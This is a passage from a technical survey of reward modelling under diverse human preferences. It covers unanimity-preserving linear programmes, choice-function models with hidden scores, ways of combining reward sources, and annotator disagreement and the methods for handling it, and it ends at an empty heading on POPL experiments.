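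$$\text{minimise } \sum_c |\varepsilon_c| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \cdot (x_a - x_b) + \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b \ge \eta \ \text{ for every pair } (a,b) \text{ in } P, \quad |\theta_j| \le 1 \text{ for every } j.$$

P contains the pairs in which a should rank above b, and η is the smallest acceptable reward gap. Without the cap on θ, scaling θ up could make the slack look arbitrarily small. P includes every unanimous pair and, if the majority preferences have no cycles, every majority pair. If there are cycles, the method orders responses by how many others beat them and drops the majority preferences that contradict this order. A response that everyone prefers to another always has fewer defeats, so the method keeps every unanimous pair.

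This is a single linear programme, and it always has a solution because enough slack can produce any ranking. With m responses, the total slack needed is at most ηm²/4, since we can set θ to zero and space the rewards η apart around zero. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases that require at least half that bound. A positive total doesn't prove that the linear model is inadequate, because a linear reward may rank every pair in P correctly but with gaps smaller than η.

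Slack exists only for responses in the training data, so when the policy writes a new response, a deployed model would have to use θ alone, and θ may violate the conditions that the slack repaired. A second programme therefore adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the amounts by which θ alone falls short of η on each pair in P. In one example, one person ranks four responses that each have a single feature. Without the penalty, θ alone reverses four of the six pairs and the total slack is 3.03. With λ = 30, it reverses only two, but the slack rises to 4.95. However large λ is, the total slack can't exceed (η + Δ√d)m²/4, where Δ is the largest distance between the features of two responses in a pair in P.

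Nasipuri and colleagues tested both programmes on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions with 2,000 statements in all, and represented each statement by 768 features from a fixed text-embedding model. The table shows the share of the pairs that each method reversed using θ alone.

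| | All pairs in P | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack plus cost for violations | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The paper's headline figure of 16.12% fewer violations is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%, so the second programme removed 92% of the violations. Most of that gain comes from majority pairs, where Bradley–Terry isn't designed to follow the majority. Bradley–Terry already made few mistakes on unanimous pairs.

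The advantage on unanimous pairs also disappeared when Nasipuri and colleagues reduced the number of features. With 150, 200, 250 or 500 features for the same number of statements, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than either programme. At 250 features, for example, it reversed 6.3% of them, compared with 8.0% for the second programme. These figures describe the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show how well any method predicts new judgements. The comparison may also be unfair to Bradley–Terry, because its training ran for at most 100 steps and used the same cap on θ, a kind of budget that can cause violations.

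### Large neural reward models

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025), a one-page summary of Micha's work with Ge and colleagues, suggests that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when preferences are diverse. The theory alone doesn't settle whether they should do so for large reward models, because the impossibility results show that some set of responses leads to a violation, not that typical sets do. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical.

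The linear results apply most directly when developers train only a reward model's final layer. Usually they train the whole network, which also changes the features. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that violations remain possible for deeper networks of fixed size and for transformers, the type of network behind language models, but they haven't proved it.

The reassuring result for unrestricted rewards doesn't transfer easily either. A large network can approximate any assignment of rewards to the training responses, but the proof also requires every source to compare every pair. In most preference datasets, people compare only responses to the same prompt, and often a single person labels each pair, so we can't tell which judgements are unanimous. Datasets that score each response on several written criteria are better suited to the proof's requirement, because a judge model can easily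 apply every criterion to every pair.

Dong and colleagues let the features vary and split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts, one from features that fail to distinguish responses and one from preferences that no single reward can reproduce. In their example, each of three responses beats the next by two to one in a cycle. A model with one yes-or-no feature can't tell two of them apart, so it predicts an even split where the true share is one-third. A second feature separates all three, but still no reward can match the data. Matching it would require three reward gaps of log 2 around the cycle, which add up to 2.08, while reward gaps around any cycle must add up to zero. On three real datasets, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

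This trade-off concerns the overall fit, and unanimity may be less of a problem. If the features can't distinguish a response from one that everyone prefers, no reward built on them can rank the two correctly, so richer features help. Richer features can also expose cycles in the preferences, but these needn't lead to violations of unanimity, because an unrestricted fit to complete comparisons respects unanimous pairs even when other preferences are cyclic.

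The repairs are harder to scale up. For 2,000 responses, the Copeland-based rule could need about two million linear programmes, and the slack method took 5 to 12 minutes on the deliberation data with a fixed set of features. Nasipuri and colleagues leave the extension to non-linear reward models open. In the meantime, a developer can test a trained reward model by collecting pairs on which all sources agree and counting how many it reverses. The test should include responses generated by the trained policy, since the largest reversal in the draft example involved a response that wasn't in the training data.

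## Reward models that leave some options unranked

Correcting a reward model's mistakes on unanimous pairs doesn't help with disputed pairs, because the model still ranks them by giving each option a single number. Some models instead predict the set of options a person would accept from a menu, and leave those options unranked against each other.

### Marking every acceptable option

Suppose an annotator marks each of the chatbot's five replies that no other reply improves on. An annotator who shares all the concerns of the patients, doctors and safety reviewers would mark every reply except Reply 3. The annotator doesn't have to score the replies or say which one is better than Reply 3. Economists use the term "choice function" for a rule that picks a subset from any menu of options.

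Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, assume that each option has several hidden scores and that people mark the undominated set. These scores play the same role as the three panels' scores, but nobody records them, so the model has to infer them from the marks. Two marked options are incomparable, not equal. Someone choosing a laptop may mark two because one is faster and the other lighter, or because they don't yet know whether they will use it for simulations or office work. Several hidden scores can represent both cases. With only one hidden score and no ties, people would always mark a single best option, and the model would be an ordinary reward model.

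### Which choices hidden scores can explain

Not every pattern of marks fits some set of hidden scores. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, set out three conditions, known as Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman:

- **Chernoff:** Anyone who chooses an option from a menu also chooses it from every smaller menu that contains it. The Borda count breaks this condition in the colour example, where it picks red from all three colours but blue from red and blue alone.
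- **Expansion:** Anyone who chooses an option from each of two menus also chooses it when the menus are combined. Suppose an annotator marks only replies that are best on at least one score. Reply 2 beats Reply 1 with doctors and Reply 4 with patients, so the annotator marks it in either pair. With all three on the menu, Reply 2 isn't best on anything, so the annotator drops it.
- **Aizerman:** Removing unchosen options never adds an option to the chosen set. In the earlier example where three annotators could outvote one, A ranked above B and B above C, but A and C were unranked. That rule picks only A from the full menu. If B is removed, it picks both A and C.

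The economist Hervé Moulin proved that a choice function meets all three conditions exactly when there is a finite collection of rankings under which the chosen options are always the undominated ones. A developer can therefore test the assumption of hidden scores by showing people overlapping menus. People make mistakes, so a few violations wouldn't rule out the assumption, but a consistent pattern of them would.

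Moulin also proved that the Chernoff and Aizerman conditions, without Expansion, characterise the rule of choosing every option that is best on at least one score. Of the five replies, this rule picks 1, 4 and 5 and rejects Reply 2, the compromise. A model built on the wrong rule could discard every compromise that people would accept. The tutorial includes a model for each rule, so a developer can compare how well the models fit.

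### Training a neural network on marks

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, train a neural network that takes a description of option i and produces its hidden scores, where z_ik is the score numbered k. Their loss has two main penalties:

$$L_{\text{chosen}} = \sum_{j\ \text{chosen}}\ \sum_{i \neq j} \max\Big(0,\ \min_k\,(1 + z_{ik} - z_{jk})\Big)$$

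$$L_{\text{rejected}} = \sum_{i\ \text{rejected}}\ \min_{j \neq i}\ \sum_k \max(0,\ 1 + z_{ik} - z_{jk})$$

The penalty for chosen options is zero if each of them leads every other option by at least one point on some hidden score. The penalty for rejected options is zero if, for each of them, some other option leads by at least one point on every hidden score. Otherwise, the penalty depends on how far short the option that comes closest to such a lead falls.

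If the hidden scores equalled the three panels' scores, the penalty for the four chosen replies would be zero. Reply 3 would have a penalty of 1, because Reply 2 scores one point higher than Reply 3 with patients and doctors but ties with it on safety. Raising Reply 2's hidden safety score from 5 to 6 would remove the penalty.

The full loss adds two further terms:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{\text{chosen}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{rejected}} + \alpha_3 L_{\text{distance}} + \alpha_4 \sum_i \lVert z_i \rVert$$

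The distance term pushes options with similar descriptions toward similar hidden scores. The last term keeps the scores near zero, since adding the same amount to every option's score would change nothing else in the loss. The four weights add up to 1, and Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier tune them on separate data. These weights balance the training penalties, not the hidden scores.

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier tested the method on 14 artificial problems, most from standard collections for optimisation with several objectives. Each problem had 40,960 menus of ten options. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of chosen options and the share of rejected options that the network predicted correctly. Random guessing gets 50% on this measure. The network did better than that on every problem and exceeded 90% on five. It had only two hidden scores throughout, although some problems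 had five objectives. Removing the distance term made the predictions significantly worse, so the method depends partly on similar options having similar merits.

### A version that measures its own uncertainty

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga replace the network with Gaussian processes, one for each hidden score. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. They start by assuming that similar options have similar scores, and each marked menu then narrows the range of plausible scores.

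The model also allows for mistakes. Let D(o, v) be the probability that option o appears better than option v on all d hidden scores:

$$D(o,v) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i(o) - u_i(v)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here u_i is the hidden score numbered i, σ sets how error-prone the person is, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If someone marks the set C and rejects the set R, the likelihood of those marks is

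$$\prod_{\{o,v\} \subseteq C} \big(1 - D(o,v) - D(v,o)\big)\ \prod_{v \in R} \Big(1 - \prod_{o \in C} \big(1 - D(o,v)\big)\Big).$$

The product over pairs in C is high when no marked option dominates another. The product over R is high when each rejected option is dominated by at least one marked option.

Suppose a menu has two options, o and v, with two hidden scores. If o leads v by σ on both scores, the person marks only o with probability 0.84 × 0.84, or 71%, both with probability 27%, and only v with probability 3%. If o leads by σ on one score and trails by σ on the other, the person marks both with probability 73%. With a single hidden score, D(o, v) and D(v, o) always add up to 1, so the probability of marking both is zero.

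To choose the number of hidden scores, Benavoli and colleagues fit the model with one, then two, and so on, until its estimated predictions get worse. For each number, they estimate how well the model would predict each menu's marks from all the other menus. They can do this by reweighting samples from a single fit, without refitting the model for every menu left out. On data about 3D-printed parts, where three measured qualities determined the choices, the estimates for one to five hidden scores were −16,335, −186, −152, −160 and −170. Higher is better, so the method correctly selected three. It also correctly selected three on four other real datasets.

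The method is less reliable when data is scarce. Benavoli, Piga and Azzimonti (2021), in *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation*, tested an earlier version on choices that depended on two hidden scores. It found the right number of scores in 4 of 10 runs with 30 marked menus, and in all 10 with 300. When it was wrong, it always found too many, which leaves more options unranked than necessary but doesn't force a ranking. The accuracy of its predicted sets rose from 32% with 30 menus to 72% with 300. A comparison model given the true scores reached 77%, so with enough menus, marks can be nearly as informative as scores. But few annotators would mark 300 menus, and responses from a language model probably differ in more than two ways.

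Larger menus also make learning harder, because the marks don't show which chosen option beats each rejected one, and a larger menu has more candidates. Even with plenty of data, the marks determine only how each hidden score ranks the options, not what it measures, so a developer who found three hidden scores couldn't assume that one of them measured safety.

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga compared the Gaussian-process version with the neural network on ten benchmark problems. The Gaussian process predicted choices more accurately, and the network often failed to find hidden scores consistent even with its training data. But a Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the amount of data unless the developer uses approximations.

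### Forcing a choice

Most preference datasets don't let annotators mark both responses as acceptable. Benavoli and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy on the five real datasets. For pairs on which the three measured qualities conflicted, they either labelled both options acceptable, to train the set-valued model, or forced a preference, to train ordinary single-score models. The set-valued model predicted 88% to 93% of held-out choices correctly. A standard single-score model scored 83% to 93% when the majority of the three qualities decided each forced preference, and 74% to 84% when a coin flip did. Under the majority rule, the single-score model did better on one dataset, by 93% to 91%. The comparison favours the set-valued model because the choices came from applying dominance to physical measurements, which is the rule that model assumes, and people may not follow it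 so closely.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that forced choices can make a perfectly rational person look noisy. They consider someone who judges options by two utilities. When forced to choose between incomparable options, this person adds the utilities with weights w and 1 − w, using a new w each time. Each w is drawn from a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, with mean t. The larger the parameter s, the less w varies.

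Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the leads of x over y on the two utilities. The person chooses x when wΔ₁ + (1 − w)Δ₂ is positive. For large s, this weighted lead is roughly normally distributed, with mean tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂ and standard deviation τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|, so

$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\Delta_1 + (1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right), \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{t(1-t)}{s}.$$

Suppose one annotator judges replies by two criteria that happen to match the patients' and doctors' scores, with t = 0.5 and s = 25, so that τ = 0.1. Reply 1 scores (9, 2) and Reply 2 scores (6, 6), so Reply 1 leads by 3 on one criterion and trails by 4 on the other. Its weighted lead averages −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The annotator therefore chooses Reply 1 with probability Φ(−0.71), or 24%, and Reply 2 otherwise. Reply 2 scores one point higher than Reply 3 on both criteria, so the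 annotator always chooses Reply 2 over Reply 3, whatever the weights.

The annotator has made no mistake in reversing their preference between Replies 1 and 2, though the reversals look like carelessness in a dataset. They also differ from the noise in the Bradley–Terry model, where people are less consistent when rewards are close together. This annotator is inconsistent only when the criteria conflict. A developer who discarded such labels as unreliable would remove the evidence of that conflict.

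### When an agent decides whether to ask

The apparent noise can also discourage an AI agent from consulting people. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon study an agent that proposes an action and then carries it out, drops it or lets a person decide. Suppose the agent has fitted a single score to the annotator's choices and is certain that Reply 2 is worth 6 and Reply 1 is worth 5.5, their averages over the two criteria. Sending Reply 2 gives a score of 6, while letting the annotator choose gives an expected score of 0.76 × 6 + 0.24 × 5.5 = 5.88, so the agent doesn't ask.

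This result depends on the agent's certainty. An agent that tracks its uncertainty may still defer to someone who seems noisy, if it has enough to learn from them. In 1,000 simulations with noisy preferences, an agent that used only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while agents that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

If people may answer "neither", the agent can learn both utilities and compare actions by dominance. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that deferring to a rational person is never dominated in this setting, whether or not the agent is uncertain. This is weaker than proving that the agent will defer. When actions are incomparable, their agent remains undecided and takes no action, so a working system would need a tie-breaking rule, such as referring these cases to a person.

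They conclude that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start, because annotators generally can't report incomparability. That goes further than the proof, which concerns agents that decide for themselves whether to accept supervision. For a chatbot that never makes such a decision, the main harm from forced choices is a less accurate reward model. Wang doubts that annotators can distinguish incomparability from indifference and ignorance, so it is also uncertain how well a "neither" button would work. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon model incomparability separately from cases where a person can't choose because two options have almost the same utility, but a "neither" button would collect both kinds of answer.

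### Keeping several reward functions

A developer could also represent conflict by keeping a probability distribution over reward functions that each rank every option, without committing to one. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) takes this approach to conflicts between types of feedback. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. The distribution learned from her words and the one learned from her behaviour can each be concentrated on different rewards, and at least one must be wrong. Multiplying the two distributions, which is how Bayes' rule combines independent evidence, works badly here because every candidate reward is very unlikely under one of them.

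Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead look for a broader distribution with four properties, which they call desiderata. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a flight's price and duration.

- **Mixed features:** The distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other, in case each input is wrong about different features.
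- **Intermediate trade-offs:** It should include rewards that trade features off at rates between those of the inputs.
- **Informativeness:** Where both inputs lead to the same behaviour, so should the rewards in the distribution. If both would have a household robot use soap on the dishes, the robot shouldn't need to ask about soap.
- **Balance:** It should produce each input's preferred behaviour about equally often.

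Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines two reward functions through the behaviour they produce instead of averaging their weights. It draws a random fraction b and simulates action sequences, a fraction b of them from an agent pursuing one reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the other. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, then finds a single reward that would produce this mixture. Repeating this with new values of b gives a distribution over rewards.

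Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that if an agent plans with the same slight randomness as the method's simulations, each resulting reward leads to average behaviour between that of the two inputs. An agent that follows any of these rewards therefore does no worse, by the true reward, than one that follows the worse input. MIRD satisfies the strictest form of informativeness and also balance, but neither of the other two desiderata. A variant called MIRD-IF simulates agents with every mixture of the inputs' feature weights. It satisfies only a weak form of informativeness but all three of the other desiderata.

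They tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen, where an agent can make flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. No step is reversible. One input reward gave 3 for cake and 0 for toast, and the other gave the reverse. Both gave 1 for pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour unused, because cake and toast might both be worthless. Either behaviour can be right, depending on how far the developer trusts the inputs' agreement that something is better than pasta.

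In another test, one input rewarded only toast, with a value of 1, and the other rewarded only cake, with values from 0.01 to 0.7. An agent that added the rewards together always made toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the larger reward overrode the smaller one less often than with any other method, though the agent sometimes did nothing instead of making dough. Working with behaviour therefore reduces the influence of each reward's scale, one of the main problems with fixed weights. But the kitchen task is far simpler than anything a language model does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that generating even one sample could require a prohibitive amount of computation in realistic settings.

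### How uncertain weights become fixed weights

Keeping a distribution over rewards doesn't by itself leave any options unranked. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant that must book one of four flights for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest flight, which suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings favour cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Each flight is cheaper or shorter than every other, so none is dominated. The last column gives the expected reward if both rewards are equally likely.

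| Flight | Reward (−1, −9) | Reward (−9, −1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

An assistant that maximises expected reward books the $2 flight, although neither reward ranks it highest. Fixed weights of −5 per dollar and −5 per hour give exactly the same totals. The same thing happens with any distribution over weights w_i, because an option's scores s_i(x) don't depend on which weights are correct:

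$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x)\Big] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i]\, s_i(x)$$

An agent that can't learn anything more therefore acts as if it were certain of the average weights, so its probabilities become a hidden set of fixed weights. If the assistant gives the time-focused reward a probability below 12.5%, it books the $1 flight. It books the $2 flight between 12.5% and about 59%, the $6 flight from there to about 81%, and the $9 flight above that. The choice also depends on the scale of each reward. At even odds, the assistant would book the $9 flight instead of the $2 flight if the time-focused reward were ten times larger.

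The probabilities create this complete ranking. If the assistant ranked one flight above another only when both rewards agreed, as with the sets of weights that Danan and colleagues describe, all four flights would stay unranked.

The collapse no longer determines what the agent does if it can learn more before acting. Suppose Alice can tell the assistant which reward is right. It will then book either the $9 flight or the $1 flight, and in both cases the reward is −18. Asking is therefore worth up to 17 points compared with booking the $2 flight immediately. In general,

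$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_x R(x)\big] \ge \max_x \mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\big],$$

because an agent that chooses after learning the reward R can pick a different option for each answer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon use the same inequality to prove that an uncertain agent should defer to a rational person when asking is free. An agent certain of the average weights would see no benefit in asking, so here the spread of the distribution affects what the agent does.

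The kitchen agent avoids the collapse without asking questions. Before each action, it calculates a penalty for how much the action would reduce what it could still achieve under each reward, counting only losses. A gain under one reward can't cancel a loss under another, so the penalty depends on the whole distribution, not only its average. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider asking questions one of the main uses for such a distribution, but they didn't test an agent that does so.

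Asking questions helps only if one of the rewards is the true one. Alice may know which flight she wants, or may work it out when the assistant asks. But if the two rewards belong to patients and doctors who want different things, no evidence will show that one of them is the true reward. The probabilities are then weights on the two groups, and an agent that maximises expected reward will keep using them however many questions it asks.

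## Annotator disagreement: error, values and unlabelled groups

Under the dominance rule, a single objection keeps a pair unranked, so a developer needs to know whether objections reflect people's views or mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and signal when it comes from annotators' beliefs and experiences. Developers should remove the causes of noise and preserve the signal, but a dataset records only annotators' choices, not the reasons for them.

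### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets previously public only in combined form. In MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements and recorded the causes. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

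| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Answering versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
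| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Even the last row covers not careless labels but faults in the responses that some annotators missed or minded less than others. Sorting disagreements into categories also required judgement, and researchers who classified the same disagreements agreed only moderately. Still, most of the causes are matters of taste or unclear requests. A veto over the length of a reply is harder to defend than a veto over its safety, and a chatbot could often settle the matter by asking the user.

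Studies that look for signs of careless annotation have found little evidence of it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses a hate-speech dataset in which annotators label each post and highlight the words that justify the label. On a scale from 0 to 1, highlights overlapped about as much between annotators who chose different labels (0.586 on average) as between those who chose the same one (0.568), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Misreadings should have led annotators to highlight different words, so those who disagreed seem to have read the same words and applied different thresholds. With three annotators per post and no demographic data, the study can't show whether those thresholds are cultural or personal.

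In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators of toxic comments reviewed their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers they accepted as equally right, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were about interpretation, and annotators usually accepted that the other reading was valid.

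Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, also argue that several responses can be acceptable at once. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent, which can be answered with 1957 for Malaya or 1963 for the larger federation. They asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have given a figure of about 80%.

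Other evidence suggests that many labels don't reflect a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 44 cases in which someone rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. It classifies 57% as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference. One annotator, for example, gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another 32% were preferences constructed on the spot, 9% were measurement problems such as misreading the task, and one case was a genuine but unsettled opinion. These shares describe only the ratings that conflicted, so they don't show that most labels lack a real preference behind them.

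Indecision also shows in how annotators read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that those who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. A lone dissenter may therefore have come close to choosing the other response.

### What happens when developers remove disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested five ways of handling disagreement. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, fine-tuned seven language models on the toxicity ratings, and measured how much less toxic the models became. The figures below are averages across the models.

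| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. It also gave the models about three times as many training examples, since each response had about three raters. But averaging, which combines the ratings for each response into one, did almost as well, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Unlike a majority vote, an average retains some information about the minority's ratings.

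The strict-agreement result probably reflects a shortage of data. Raters gave different scores in 85% of cases, partly because a 4 and a 5 counted as disagreement, so few responses remained. The experiment also measured only toxicity, as scored by another language model, and lower toxicity doesn't show that the models represented minority views better.

Removing unreliable annotators can also change the aggregate judgement. In a dataset of harm ratings, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have used them to screen these people out in advance.

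### Strict unanimity with imperfect annotators

Suppose 20 annotators all prefer Reply 2 to Reply 3, but each independently clicks the wrong reply 10% of the time. The chance that all 20 labels favour Reply 2 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. In the other 88% of cases, at least one wrong click leaves the pair unranked, and the filter keeps Reply 3, which nobody prefers. Adding annotators makes this more likely, as the chance of unanimous labels falls to 0.5% with 50. With 20 annotators and an error rate of 1%, that chance would be 82%.

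With small panels, the opposite mistake, missing a real disagreement, is more of a concern. If two of three annotators prefer x, one prefers y, and each mislabels 10% of the time, then only the one who prefers y mislabels in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%, of cases. All three labels then favour x, and the filter may discard y even though one annotator prefers it.

One fix is to have each annotator label the pair several times and use their most common answer. With five labels each, an annotator's error rate falls from 10% to 0.9%, and the chance that all 20 annotators agree rises from 12% to 84%. This preserves every annotator's veto, but it requires 100 labels for a single pair. It also reduces only errors that vary from one occasion to the next, so someone who always misunderstands the instructions will still give the same wrong answer each time.

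### Accepting near-unanimity

Ranking a pair overrules fewer people when nearly everyone agrees, but too low a threshold for agreement can produce cycles. In Condorcet's cycle, three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, so two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A rule that accepts two-thirds majorities therefore accepts the whole cycle. Requiring more than two-thirds would prevent this, because the three steps would need more than six votes in total, and each of the three voters supports only two steps.

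The same argument works for any number of options m. No voter's ranking can support all m steps of a cycle, because that would place an option above itself. So the average support for a step is at most (m − 1)/m of the voters, and requiring a larger share to rank one option above another rules out cycles. Bossert and Suzumura's theorem gives this same limit. The table applies the limit to 20 annotators who truly agree but each err 10% of the time.

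| Options | Required share | Matching labels needed | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | over 67% | 14 of 20 | 99.8% |
| 5 | over 80% | 17 of 20 | 87% |
| 10 | over 90% | 19 of 20 | 39% |
| 20 | over 95% | 20 of 20 | 12% |

Near-unanimity therefore works well for short lists of options. In a very large panel with a 10% error rate, about 90% of the labels will be right, so a true consensus passes reliably only if the required share is below 90%, which is the case when there are fewer than ten options. In general, with m options, the error rate must be below 1/m, and hiring more annotators doesn't change that limit.

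The proof also assumes that each annotator's labels form a ranking. An annotator who errs independently on 10% of pairs will give circular answers about three options 9% of the time. If 20 such annotators truly agree, a cycle in the group's rankings is still very unlikely, because most of them would have to make the same mistake.

The rule's main weakness is that it can't distinguish mistakes from sincere disagreement. With five options, it overrules up to three people in 20, whether they made a mistake or hold a different view. Some weighted methods have a similar problem. Pan, Yu and colleagues aim to preserve minority preferences in *FGD-Align*, but when their method estimates the consensus, it gives zero weight to annotators whose answers are far from everyone else's. A later step includes those annotators again, weighted by how close they are to that consensus.

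### Pareto Optimal Preference Learning

If objections come from groups with different values, a developer could learn a separate reward function for each group. But many datasets don't record which group an annotator belongs to. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) try to find these reward functions without group labels. Their method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), treats each comparison as a separate source of judgement. A candidate reward function passes a comparison if it ranks the two responses as the annotator did. One candidate dominates another if it passes every comparison the other passes and at least one more.

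POPL searches for undominated candidates by lexicase selection:

1. Start with a set of random reward functions and put the comparisons in random order.
2. Go through the comparisons one at a time, keeping only the candidates that pass. If no remaining candidate passes a comparison, skip it.
3. When one candidate is left or the comparisons run out, copy a surviving candidate into a new set.
4. Repeat with new random orders until the new set is full, then add a little random noise to each candidate and start the next round.

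Suppose a patient chose Reply 1 over Reply 4, a doctor chose Reply 4 over Reply 1, and someone chose Reply 2 over Reply 3. The candidates are the patients' reward function, the doctors', and a faulty one that matches the patients' except that it ranks Reply 3 above Reply 2. If the patient's comparison comes before the doctor's, it eliminates the doctors' function, and the choice of Reply 2 over Reply 3 eliminates the faulty one. If the doctor's comparison comes first, only the doctors' function remains. The faulty function is never selected, because the patients' function dominates it. Over many random orders, each group's function is selected some of the time.

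This works only if the candidate reward functions are fairly inflexible. When each pair has a single label, a flexible enough function could often agree with every comparison from both groups, and it would dominate a function that represents only one group. In the language-model experiment, POPL adjusts only the last layer of an existing reward model, which makes it harder for one candidate to fit all the labels.

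### The theorem and its definition

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues state a theorem to justify the search. They define a policy as Pareto optimal within a set if it passes some comparison that no other policy in the set passes. According to the theorem, if annotators make no errors, any policy that is optimal for one group is Pareto optimal among all possible policies when judged by the comparisons from all groups.

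This definition is stricter than being undominated. Suppose there are three candidates and three comparisons. The first candidate passes comparisons 1 and 2, the second passes 2 and 3, and the third passes 1 and 3. None dominates another, because in any pair, each candidate passes a comparison that the other fails. But each comparison has two candidates that pass it, so none of the three is Pareto optimal under this definition.

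The definition excludes every policy when all possible policies are allowed. If a policy passes a comparison, another with very slightly different probabilities passes it too, so no policy is ever the only one to pass. The theorem therefore can't be true under this definition. The proof uses ordinary dominance instead. It assumes that another policy does at least as well on every comparison, and concludes that this other policy would then be the optimal one for the group.

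Even with ordinary dominance, the proof has a gap when comparisons are missing. Suppose patients prefer Reply 2 to Reply 3 and Reply 1 to Reply 4, but have labelled only the first pair. Doctors have labelled only the second pair, preferring Reply 4. A policy that follows the patients' true preferences passes the patients' comparison and fails the doctors'. A policy that ranks Reply 2 above Reply 3 and Reply 4 above Reply 1 passes both, so it dominates the first policy. Requiring every group to label every pair in the data would repair the theorem, though few preference datasets meet that condition. With complete labels, any policy that passed an extra comparison would have to fail one of the group's own.

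Lexicase selection still works as a search method. A full pass through the comparisons never selects a candidate that another candidate in the pool dominates. In the gridworld and robotics experiments, though, each selection used only a batch of comparisons, so the guarantee covered only that batch.

### Experiments with Pareto Optimal Preference Learning

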